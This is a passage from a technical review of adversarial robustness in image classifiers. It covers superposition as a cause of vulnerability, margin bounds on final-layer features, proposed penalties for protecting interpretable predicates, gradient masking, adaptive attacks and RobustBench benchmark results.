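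Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea much further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 properties into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them, varying how often each property was present. Rarer properties led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between properties was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

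Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those layers contained less superposition. The average number of active dictionary entries in the last group of layers rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD.

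That is a 2.8-fold increase next to the layer that holds VisionLogic's predicates, and it looks very much like the new-activation cause. But a one-step attack raised the count only to 128. And if the dictionary came from clean pictures, describing any unusual output may take many entries, whatever made it unusual.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to this layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights that read out classes $j$ and $k$, the most efficient change for moving the answer from $j$ to $k$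 is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

This change also alters the evidence for other classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$. PGD did not use the formula, but its changes pointed in almost the same direction as the formula's, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer to one number per class, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

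They then trained vision transformers on real photographs with a narrow layer before the head. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared these score changes with the overlaps between the classes' weights, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

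The 0.16 matters at least as much as the 0.89, because attacks still succeeded with ten numbers, when there was little interference left to exploit. Shi and colleagues note that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat across widths. In these networks, interference seems to have shaped the attacks without being the main reason they worked. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and leave open whether it is necessary.

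It may still matter in networks without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Later work makes a simple link less likely. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many properties a network effectively stores from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's dictionary. Adversarial training lowered this number in small networks with hard tasks and raised it in large networks with easy ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. A robust network can therefore store more properties near its output than a normally trained one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that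 robustness comes from storing less. However, both this measure and Gorton and Lewis's depend on how well the autoencoders work.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two explanations. He gave a small network 30 strong properties and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing for the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. With fewer properties to store, it had less superposition. The setup partly built in this result. The strong properties were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and by a rough calculation the attacker's limit was about five to seven times the largest value a weak property could take, so any weak property was easy to overwrite. The evidence so far fits the verdict of Shi and colleagues that overlap can cause vulnerability in controlled cases, but that how often it does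 so in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

### One feature, hundreds of classes

Protecting predicates has drawbacks when classes share features, whichever explanation is correct. VisionLogic's predicate 1878, which responds to both fox ears and church tops, is a small case. A more serious one is the ConvNeXt-Base feature that Geng and colleagues found in 534 classes with a cut-off of 1% of a class's images, and in 465 classes with a cut-off of 5%. In Swin-T, the most striking example appeared in 327 classes at the 1% cut-off and 241 at the 5% cut-off.

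Geng and colleagues gave each class its own threshold partly because a shared feature may stand for different things in different classes. That helps with explanation, but it gives a defender conflicting requirements. In the invented network, feature 2 has a threshold of 2.4 for fox and 3.6 for church. Keeping the fox predicate on and the church predicate off means keeping the feature between those values on every fox photograph. One of the normal training foxes had a value of 5.1, so the rule would penalise an unattacked picture. A feature shared by hundreds of classes could have hundreds of thresholds, and switching off every rival's predicate would often mean switching off the right class's predicate too.

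The evidence doesn't show that predicate 1878 is an example of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that a neuron responding to several things isn't enough by itself to show superposition, because such neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give every property its own. Predicate 1878 may simply detect triangles. If so, there are no two properties to separate, and a defender would have to protect the same triangle detector for both foxes and churches.

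### Every error passes through the features

The best reply to the "symptom" objection comes from the final layer itself. The scores depend on the picture only through the features, so the effect of an attack on the score of class $k$ is

$$F_k(x') - F_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{kj}\,\big(z_j(x') - z_j(x)\big).$$

If the features stay stable, so do the scores and the label. This holds whether the disturbance began in the first layer or the last, and whether it used a fragile pattern or interference. It also holds wherever in the network the defender enforces the stability.

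The strength of the objection depends on how the defender protects the features. It is strong if the defender leaves the encoder alone and tries to correct the features afterwards, because the defender would have to know what the features should have been, and only the attacked picture is available at test time. The defender could instead train the network with a penalty on feature changes. Although this penalty is defined on the features, its gradient runs back through the encoder, so the defence acts on the whole network. It therefore adjusts the weights that, according to the objection, cause the error.

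Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reply. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture $x$, started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's final features nearly matched those of $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2.$$

Here $g$ is the encoder and $x_r$ is the new picture, which keeps the label of $x$. Ilyas and colleagues then trained fresh networks on the new pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. These networks had good accuracy on normal test pictures and considerable robustness. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the fresh networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. The results held when the fresh networks had a different architecture.

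The final features of a robust network contain enough information to make another network robust, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to define a defence at that layer. But those features came from a network that had already been adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't show how to make them stable in the first place. Keeping every feature stable under every allowed change to the input is at least as hard as protecting the label.

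The reply also concerns feature values, but predicates record only which side of a threshold a value is on. The guarantee therefore applies to a defence of the predicates only if the defence also limits how far the values can move.

### Telling the two views apart

One could test how much of an error is due to the predicates by setting a few of an attacked picture's features back to their clean values and recomputing the label. Restoring all the features always brings back the original label, so the test should measure how few are enough. If restoring the features whose predicates switched corrects most errors, and restoring the same number of randomly chosen features does not, the errors are due to the predicates. If the label usually stays wrong after the switched features are restored, the attack must work through many smaller shifts that never cross a threshold.

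Even a good result would apply only to attacks on an undefended network. The next step would be to train a network to keep those predicates stable and then attack it again. If the attacker can still change the label without changing the protected predicates, the weakness lies in the encoder's general sensitivity, and the predicates only showed the effect of the first attack. If new errors appear only when the protected predicates fail, the predicates are sensible to defend.

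Separating fragile patterns from interference is harder. Training on relabelled attacked pictures may not distinguish the two. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain why this training works, because interference combines parts of the network that are useful in their own right. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment is a better model for a test. In an artificial task, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

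One could do the same for "church" in an image classifier and attack fox photographs so that the network classifies them as wolves. If the church score stopped changing, overlap in the final layer was probably responsible. If it still changed, the cause would be a fragile pattern in the pixels or interference in an earlier layer. Defending against interference would require a larger representation or better-separated directions, while defending against a fragile pattern would mean giving up evidence that helps on ordinary pictures.

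## What would a defence of the predicates have to achieve, in numbers?

Because the final layer is linear, a defender can calculate how far each feature may move before the label changes.

### The margin as a budget

For a correct class $c$ and a rival $k$, let $d_j = W_{cj} - W_{kj}$ be the difference between the two classes' weights on feature $j$. The margin is then

$$F_c(x) - F_k(x) = b_c - b_k + \sum_j d_j\, z_j(x).$$

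A feature with a positive $d_j$ favours the correct class, and one with a negative $d_j$ favours the rival.

In a new made-up example, the bias difference is −1, the weight differences are 2, 1 and −3, and every predicate has a threshold of 1. On the clean picture the features are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the margin is −1 + 4 + 1.5 = 4.5. An attacker can reduce that margin to zero in several ways.

| | Features | Predicates | Margin |
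|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 2, 1.5, 0 | on, on, off | 4.5 |
| Deactivation | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | off, off, off | −0.3 |
| New activation | 2, 1.5, 2 | on, on, on | −1.5 |
| Small shifts | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | on, on, off | −0.5 |

The small shifts are the most awkward case for a defender, because keeping the predicates' truth values fixed does not stop them. Every feature moves towards its threshold but stops just short of it, so all three predicates keep their truth values and the network still gives the wrong answer. The margin can fall almost to −1 without any truth value changing, when features 1 and 2 are at 1 and feature 3 is just below 1.

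In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) divide the margin by the weight difference to find how far a single feature must move to change the label. Feature 3 would have to rise by 4.5/3 = 1.5. Feature 1 would have to fall by 2.25, but that would take it below zero, which is impossible for a ReLU feature. In this example, an attacker can change the label by activating one new feature, but one who relies on deactivation has to lower both supporting features.

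Suri and Evans also built an attack based on this idea. They chose the feature that needed the smallest move, calculated the output that this move alone would produce, and searched for a small pixel change that gave the same output. Against an ordinary VGG-19, an older convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 34.1% of pictures with pixel changes limited to 8/255. When they tried 16 features separately for each picture, at least one attempt succeeded on 99.9% of pictures, the same rate as PGD. This suggests that an attacker who fails with one feature usually has others to try. It doesn't prove that the 16 features account for all of the network's vulnerability, because the search compared only outputs and left other features free to move.

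### Bounds that keep the label safe

A defender needs limits on the feature values themselves. Suppose that, for every allowed change to the picture, feature 1 stays at least 1.5, feature 2 at least 1.2, and feature 3 at most 0.4. The margin is then at least −1 + 3 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 2. The attacker can lower the original margin of 4.5 by at most 1 through feature 1, 0.3 through feature 2 and 1.2 through feature 3.

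These limits differ from the predicates' thresholds. If the defender keeps features 1 and 2 only at their thresholds of 1, feature 3 has to stay below 2/3, even though its predicate doesn't switch on until the feature reaches 1. VisionLogic sets its thresholds to the lowest values it finds on certain training images, which doesn't ensure that they are safe limits for the margin.

In general, let $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ be the lowest and highest values that feature $j$ can take under any allowed change. The label is safe from rival $k$ if

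$$b_c - b_k + \sum_{d_j > 0} d_j\, \ell_j + \sum_{d_j < 0} d_j\, u_j > 0.$$

The defender has to check this for every rival, because each rival has its own weight differences.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) already applies this rule as the last step of a method that proves bounds layer by layer. The paper notes that subtracting the weights before applying the bounds gives a better guarantee than bounding each class's score separately. Suppose the correct class in the example has weights 3, 2 and 0 with a bias of 0, the rival has weights 1, 1 and 3 with a bias of 1, and features 1 and 2 can't exceed 2.5 and 1.8. Bounded separately, the correct class scores at least 6.9 and the rival at most 6.5, which guarantees a margin of only 0.4. But that calculation sets feature 1 to 1.5 for one class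 and 2.5 for the other, and it can't have both values in the same picture. Subtracting first restores the guarantee of 2. Lower bounds on score differences are still the goal in recent work such as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

The number of bounds needed grows quickly with the number of classes. A feature needs only a lower bound if the correct class has the largest weight on it, and only an upper bound if the correct class has the smallest. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so on average a class has about two features of each kind. Every other feature helps the class against some rivals and hurts it against others, so it needs both bounds. ReLU already keeps features from falling below zero, which may be enough of a lower bound for those that were near zero anyway. Even so, a defender who wants to protect a handful of predicates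 has to limit almost all the features.

The rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes every feature can reach its worst value at the same time. The pixels may not allow that combination, so a network can fail the test and still be robust.

### Why the selected features are not enough

Protecting a single feature may not be enough, even though the median ResNet-50 picture had only one selected feature in the September version of VisionLogic.

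In the example, with the weights just given, the method would select only feature 1. The biases alone put the rival ahead by 1 to 0, and adding feature 1 puts the correct class ahead by 6 to 3. But if a defender holds feature 1 at exactly 2, the attacker can still win by raising feature 3 above 1.5. Splitting the margin into the selected set $S$ and everything else shows why:

$$\Big[\, b_c - b_k + \sum_{j \in S} d_j z_j \Big] + \sum_{j \notin S} d_j z_j.$$

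The selection procedure only ensures that the part in brackets is positive, and here it is 3. For safety, the bracketed part must also outweigh the worst value the remaining sum can take under attack. That sum is 1.5 on the clean picture and −4.5 after the new activation, which brings the margin to 3 − 4.5 = −1.5.

The unselected features don't have to change much individually. Suppose 2,000 of them each have a weight difference of 0.05 in size, and the attacker moves each feature by 0.05 in the harmful direction. The margin falls by 5, more than the whole 4.5 in the example, quite possibly without any feature crossing a threshold.

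A short explanation may also not be a good sign. Suri and Evans argue that an ideal classifier would learn many redundant features, so that no single one has much influence. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) similarly concludes that a robust model should reduce its high-contribution features. If so, the networks whose predicates look easiest to protect, because they are few, may be among the more fragile.

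### Two penalties

The bounds can be turned into a training objective. Nobody appears to have published the exact version below, so it is an untested sketch. It uses hinge losses, which are zero while a condition holds and grow in proportion to how badly the network breaks it. Let $P$ be the set of protected features and $N$ the set of features that should stay inactive. For an attacked picture $x'$, the penalties are

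$$L_{\text{fall}}(x') = \sum_{j \in P} \max\big(0,\ \ell_j - z_j(x')\big), \qquad L_{\text{rise}}(x') = \sum_{j \in N} \max\big(0,\ z_j(x') - u_j\big).$$

Here $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ are the limits that the defender wants, which training may or may not achieve. The network would minimise

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{fall}}(x') + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rise}}(x'),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. The fall penalty addresses the deactivation cause and the rise penalty addresses the new-activation cause. With the limits of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, the three attacks in the example give these values:

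| | Margin | Fall penalty | Rise penalty | Total weighted by size of $d_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| New activation | −1.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Small shifts | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The penalties detect the small shifts because the limits are stricter than the predicates' thresholds. If the defender had used the thresholds of 1 as limits, both penalties would have been zero for that attack.

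The unweighted penalties rank the other two attacks in the wrong order. Deactivation gets 2.2 and new activation only 1.6, although new activation reduces the margin more. Multiplying each violation by the size of its weight difference corrects this. The weighted total is also the most the margin can fall below its guaranteed value of 2, so this rival can't overtake the label while the total stays below 2.

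The penalties have no effect on the clean features in the example, which satisfy all three limits, so both losses and their gradients are zero. If VisionLogic's thresholds are used as lower limits, the same is true of every training image on which the method selected the feature, because the threshold is the feature's minimum value over those images. A defender could choose stricter limits that some clean pictures break, but training would then change the features of those pictures without controlling what happens after an attack.

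The penalties therefore require generating attacked pictures throughout training. The method is a form of adversarial training with two extra terms, and it needs the same amount of computation. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate that an attack with $k$ steps multiplies the training time by roughly $k$. Their training on ImageNet used 53 graphics processors for about six days, although faster methods have appeared since.

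### Cheap penalties on clean pictures

Kannan and colleagues hoped to avoid much of this computation with penalties that need only clean pictures. Clean logit pairing pushes the class scores, or logits, of two randomly chosen pictures towards each other. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Unlike the two hinge losses, both penalties change what the network learns from clean pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

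Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained such networks again and attacked them harder in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Under PGD with default settings, their logit-squeezing network had 70.6% accuracy on MNIST. With more and larger steps and 10,000 random restarts, its accuracy fell to 5.0%, and that of clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. The logit penalties took little compute, but they caused gradient masking, making harmful changes harder for PGD to find without removing them.

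Suri and Evans tried another penalty on clean pictures, designed to stop any single feature from having too much influence. Their VGG-19 kept 92.9% accuracy on clean pictures, and PGD succeeded on 49.5% of them instead of 99.9%. Their own attack, which tried 16 features for each picture, succeeded on 66.9%, although PGD was at least as strong on the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested. Gradient masking is a likely reason that this narrower attack beat PGD by 17 points, and a stronger attack might succeed even more often. The penalty may have made the network somewhat more robust, but the PGD result exaggerates the improvement.

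### TRADES

Some well-tested defences already compare clean and attacked versions of the same picture. The best known is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a network's errors under attack into ordinary errors on clean pictures and a "boundary error". The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a point where its answer changes. Each kind of error gets its own term in the training objective:

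$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

Here $q(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two such lists differ. $\beta$ sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy on clean pictures.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and 56.43% with 1,000 steps. Standard adversarial training reached 47.04% in the same comparison. The small drop between 20 and 1,000 steps is some evidence against gradient masking, which longer attacks often overcome. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses TRADES with $\beta = 6$.

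TRADES was more robust than standard adversarial training but had lower clean accuracy, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. In a separate test with ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. Raising $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ would probably also increase robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

TRADES is a hard baseline for the predicate penalties to beat. It covers all rivals at once and lets the features change as long as the probabilities stay much the same. Scores can stay stable when the features do not, so the predicate penalties constrain the model more than a stable label requires. To be worth using, they would have to make training easier, reduce clean accuracy less, or offer something TRADES doesn't, such as an explanation that stays the same under attack.

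A possible advantage of hinges is that they don't penalise harmless movement. If an attack on the example raises feature 1 from 2 to 3, the margin over this rival grows by 2 and neither hinge adds a penalty, whereas TRADES would penalise the resulting change in the probabilities. But with a thousand classes, a movement that is harmless against one rival will often help another.

Hinge penalties also create a practical problem for the training attack. In TRADES, this attack looks for the change that makes the two lists of probabilities differ most. The difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean picture, so Zhang and colleagues add a tiny random change to start the search. The hinge penalties have zero gradient across a whole region. In the example, the penalty stays at zero until feature 1 has lost 0.5, feature 2 has lost 0.3 or feature 3 has gained 0.4, and a tiny random change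 may not get that far. The training attack and any attack used to test the finished network would therefore have to follow the classification loss or the margin as well.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, the main method of Kannan and colleagues, is a closer and more cautionary comparison. It adds a term to the adversarial training loss, the squared distance between the class scores of a clean picture and those of its attacked version. On ImageNet, under attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class with a limit of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without pairing. They offered the appealing explanation that adversarial training teaches a network that an attacked cat is still a cat, while pairing also teaches it which cat picture the attacked one came from.

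Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, using up to 1,000 PGD steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of pictures. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. The attack needed more steps to succeed against the paired network than against an ordinary one, but the paired network was no more robust. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding for that network but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

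Engstrom and colleagues also found that the released method differed from standard adversarial training in ways that could explain the weakness. It applied the classification loss to clean pictures, while standard adversarial training applies it to attacked ones. It also trained against attacks aimed at particular wrong classes, rather than against the change that would do the most harm.

Mosbach and colleagues tested the method more fairly by combining it with adversarial training on all or half of the pictures. These are their CIFAR-10 results with a small ResNet. The accuracies are so low because the limit, 16/255, is about twice the usual size.

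| Training | Clean pictures | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Pairing, no adversarial training | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial training, with pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Full adversarial training, with pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

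Logit squeezing ranks best in the table under default PGD but worst under the strongest attack. Pairing with attacked pictures does better under the strongest attack and adds about three points to half adversarial training. It changes the result of full adversarial training by only 0.3 points, which is well within chance for a test on 1,000 pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, pairing without adversarial training fell to 0.8%. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that pairing may help a little but can't rule out that this gain is partly masking.

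This history should lower expectations for the two predicate penalties. Like pairing, they aim to keep the network's internal numbers steady under attack, and pairing added little once the adversarial training was done properly.

Kannan and colleagues suggested that pairing features instead of scores might also be useful, and others have tried similar ideas. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds a loss that pulls the features of an attacked picture towards those of the clean one. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) finds the neurons whose outputs change most under attack and trains the network to stabilise them. This is probably the published method closest to the fall and rise penalties, though it doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless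 movement.

### New objects, drifting thresholds and lost accuracy

Predicates can also switch on correctly, as a church predicate should when a fox walks past a church. This causes little trouble in training as long as the defender chooses the inactive set $N$ separately for each clean picture. The church predicate is already active in that photograph, so the rise penalty does not apply to it, and no change of 8/255 could add a real church to a photograph without one. After training there is no clean version to compare with, so a system that blocks or flags new activations has to decide whether the church is really there.

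A fixed list of forbidden predicates for each class would avoid that comparison, but in some models it wouldn't forbid much. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the March version of VisionLogic, lists for each class every predicate that was active on any of its training images. Only predicates missing from that list could be forbidden. In Swin-T, the average list had 1,227 of the 1,460 usable predicates, which leaves 16% to forbid. ResNet-50 is more promising, because its average list had 567 of 1,944, which leaves 71%.

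Training can also make fixed thresholds ineffective. Suppose the encoder doubles features 1 and 2 and halves feature 3, and the final layer adjusts its weights to compensate. Every score stays the same, so the network is as easy to attack as before. But the weight differences are now 1, 0.5 and −6, so the old limits of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4 guarantee a margin of only −1.3 instead of 2. The penalties are easier to satisfy, but satisfying them no longer ensures a positive margin.

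Networks do take shortcuts like this. When Suri and Evans directly penalised features that needed only a small move to change the label, the network inflated its scores or made its weights extremely small. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they added perturbations to hidden layers during training, units with no upper limit on their output produced much larger values, which made the perturbations small by comparison.

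A defender could prevent this by freezing the final layer, much as some concept-based methods keep their concept classifiers fixed during retraining. The limits would then guarantee the same margin throughout, but all the robustness would have to come from the encoder. Recalculating the limits as the weights change would give the network more freedom, but the training target would keep changing.

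A more drastic option is to replace the final layer with the rules, so that the predicates actually make the decision. Geng and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses on clean ImageNet pictures, using the rules from March 2025.

| | Original network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.86% | 57.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.76% | 67.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07% | 64.95% |
| Swin-T | 81.47% | 64.56% |

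The loss is between 16 and 23 percentage points, even before any attack on the rules. Geng and colleagues note that the ConvNeXt rules reach 80.33% on the pictures that the correct class's rules can explain. That figure overstates their accuracy, because it uses the correct answer to leave out pictures that the rules had no chance of getting right. In practice, a defence would have to keep the original final layer and use the predicates as targets during training.

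## How can one tell whether protected predicates hold under attack?

A defender can check whether a network's protected predicates hold by attacking it and counting the failures, or by trying to prove that no change to a picture within a set size limit causes a failure. Testing works on networks of any size, but it covers only the attacks tried so far. A proof covers every attack within the size limit, but is much harder to get for large networks. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

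### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks, six of the seven defences with gradient masking failed completely and one failed partly. The four tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops activations, was among those that fell to 0%. The two tested on ImageNet also fell to 0%. The last, tested on MNIST, kept 55%, although the principle behind it offers no protection against an ideal attack. The two defences without gradient masking both used adversarial training.

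The gradient was unusable in these defences because some step had no derivative, the network behaved randomly, or a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can get past a hard predicate threshold by replacing it with a smooth curve when computing gradients, so anyone testing a defence with hard thresholds has to do the same.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attacker who can only query the network beats one who sees inside it, random search finds harmful changes that gradients miss, an attack with no size limit still fails on some pictures, and raising the size limit doesn't help the attacker. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False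 Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences included some kind of adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. These tests didn't reliably expose weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the inventors of almost all had already tried adaptive attacks. In most cases the new attacks reduced accuracy to that of an undefended baseline network. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general.

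The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had combined their idea with adversarial training but generated the training images with a weak attack, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

A subtler fault was a loss that didn't measure the attacker's success, so that even a perfect search for the highest loss could miss an adversarial example. Tests of a predicate defence could easily have this fault, for example if the tester looks for the change that switches the most predicates. The earlier attack by small shifts changes the label without switching any predicates, so it would score zero, and the tester might conclude that the network is safe.

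Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that detect adversarial examples fail against "feature adversaries". The attacker picks a real picture of another class and alters the attacked picture until its features at some inner layer match those of the real one. If the match at the final layer is close enough, every predicate has the same value as on a genuine picture of that class, and no check on the predicates can tell the two apart. A monitor that checks only predicates therefore needs a test against this kind of attack. In a separate re-evaluation, Carlini defeated a detector that steers neurons linked to facial attributes.

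### Repairing features at test time

Some defences leave the trained network unchanged and instead adjust each new picture or the network's activations on it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10 and found all nine less robust than originally reported. Five of the results follow, each with the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

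| What the defence does | Reported | Measured | Without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects hidden activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Adds a stabilising layer after the encoder | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Adjusts the picture by a hand-crafted objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Cleans the picture with a self-supervised objective | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
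| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The defence that corrects hidden activations comes closest to repairing predicates. It assumes that an attack distorts the activations more with each layer. At each layer, it compares the activations with a simplified reconstruction and adds offsets to bring the two closer. Its figures are for a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the limit in the other rows. The figure originally reported for the usual limit of 8/255 was only 11%.

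Four of the nine defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The generative model added 33.7 points to an undefended network, but adversarial training adds more and takes a fraction of the compute to run.

The stabilising layer shows how a standard test can mislead. Croce and colleagues first attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and passed the resulting pictures to the defended network, which classified 60.9% of them correctly. But AutoAttack returns the clean picture whenever it fails, and it doesn't try to make an error more confident once the label has changed. Most of the pictures in the test were therefore clean. When they used attacks that kept raising the loss on every picture, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the network without the layer.

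### The scores to beat

AutoAttack lets researchers compare defences without each tuning their own attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the network. A picture counts as robust if all four fail. This test is harsher than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, TRADES scored 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

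RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks the defence by a lower figure if somebody has found a stronger attack. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each picture. It would therefore exclude a classifier that decides by hard predicate rules, but could accept one that only uses predicates as training targets.

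On CIFAR-10, when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the best network has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million synthetic pictures for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% however large the networks become. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer show the class on their label.

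*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 networks from RobustBench. Its highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, is 62.12%. The network with that score uses MeanSparse, which is added to a trained network and removes small deviations of its features from their average. The score may be slightly too high, judging by what happened to other networks with similar additions. The CIFAR-100 row in the table below comes from the RobustBench ranking for a similar dataset with 100 classes.

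| Addition to a robust network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Same network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stabilising layer on a CIFAR-10 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

All four additions appear to help under AutoAttack, but none helps under the best known attack, which for MeanSparse used an approximate gradient for the added step. Two of the losses are under a point and may mean little. Because apparent gains can disappear this way, *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's founding paper, asks outsiders for adaptive attacks. The leaderboard also lists k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, at 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger version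 of the same attacks.

A first experiment with predicate penalties is best compared with an adversarially trained network of the same design, data and training time. It doesn't have to reach 73.71%, because most of the leading networks are very large and a research group would probably start with something like a ResNet-18. The best ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 list trained without extra or synthetic pictures reaches 52.48%, and a similar network trained with 100 million synthetic pictures reaches 58.50%.

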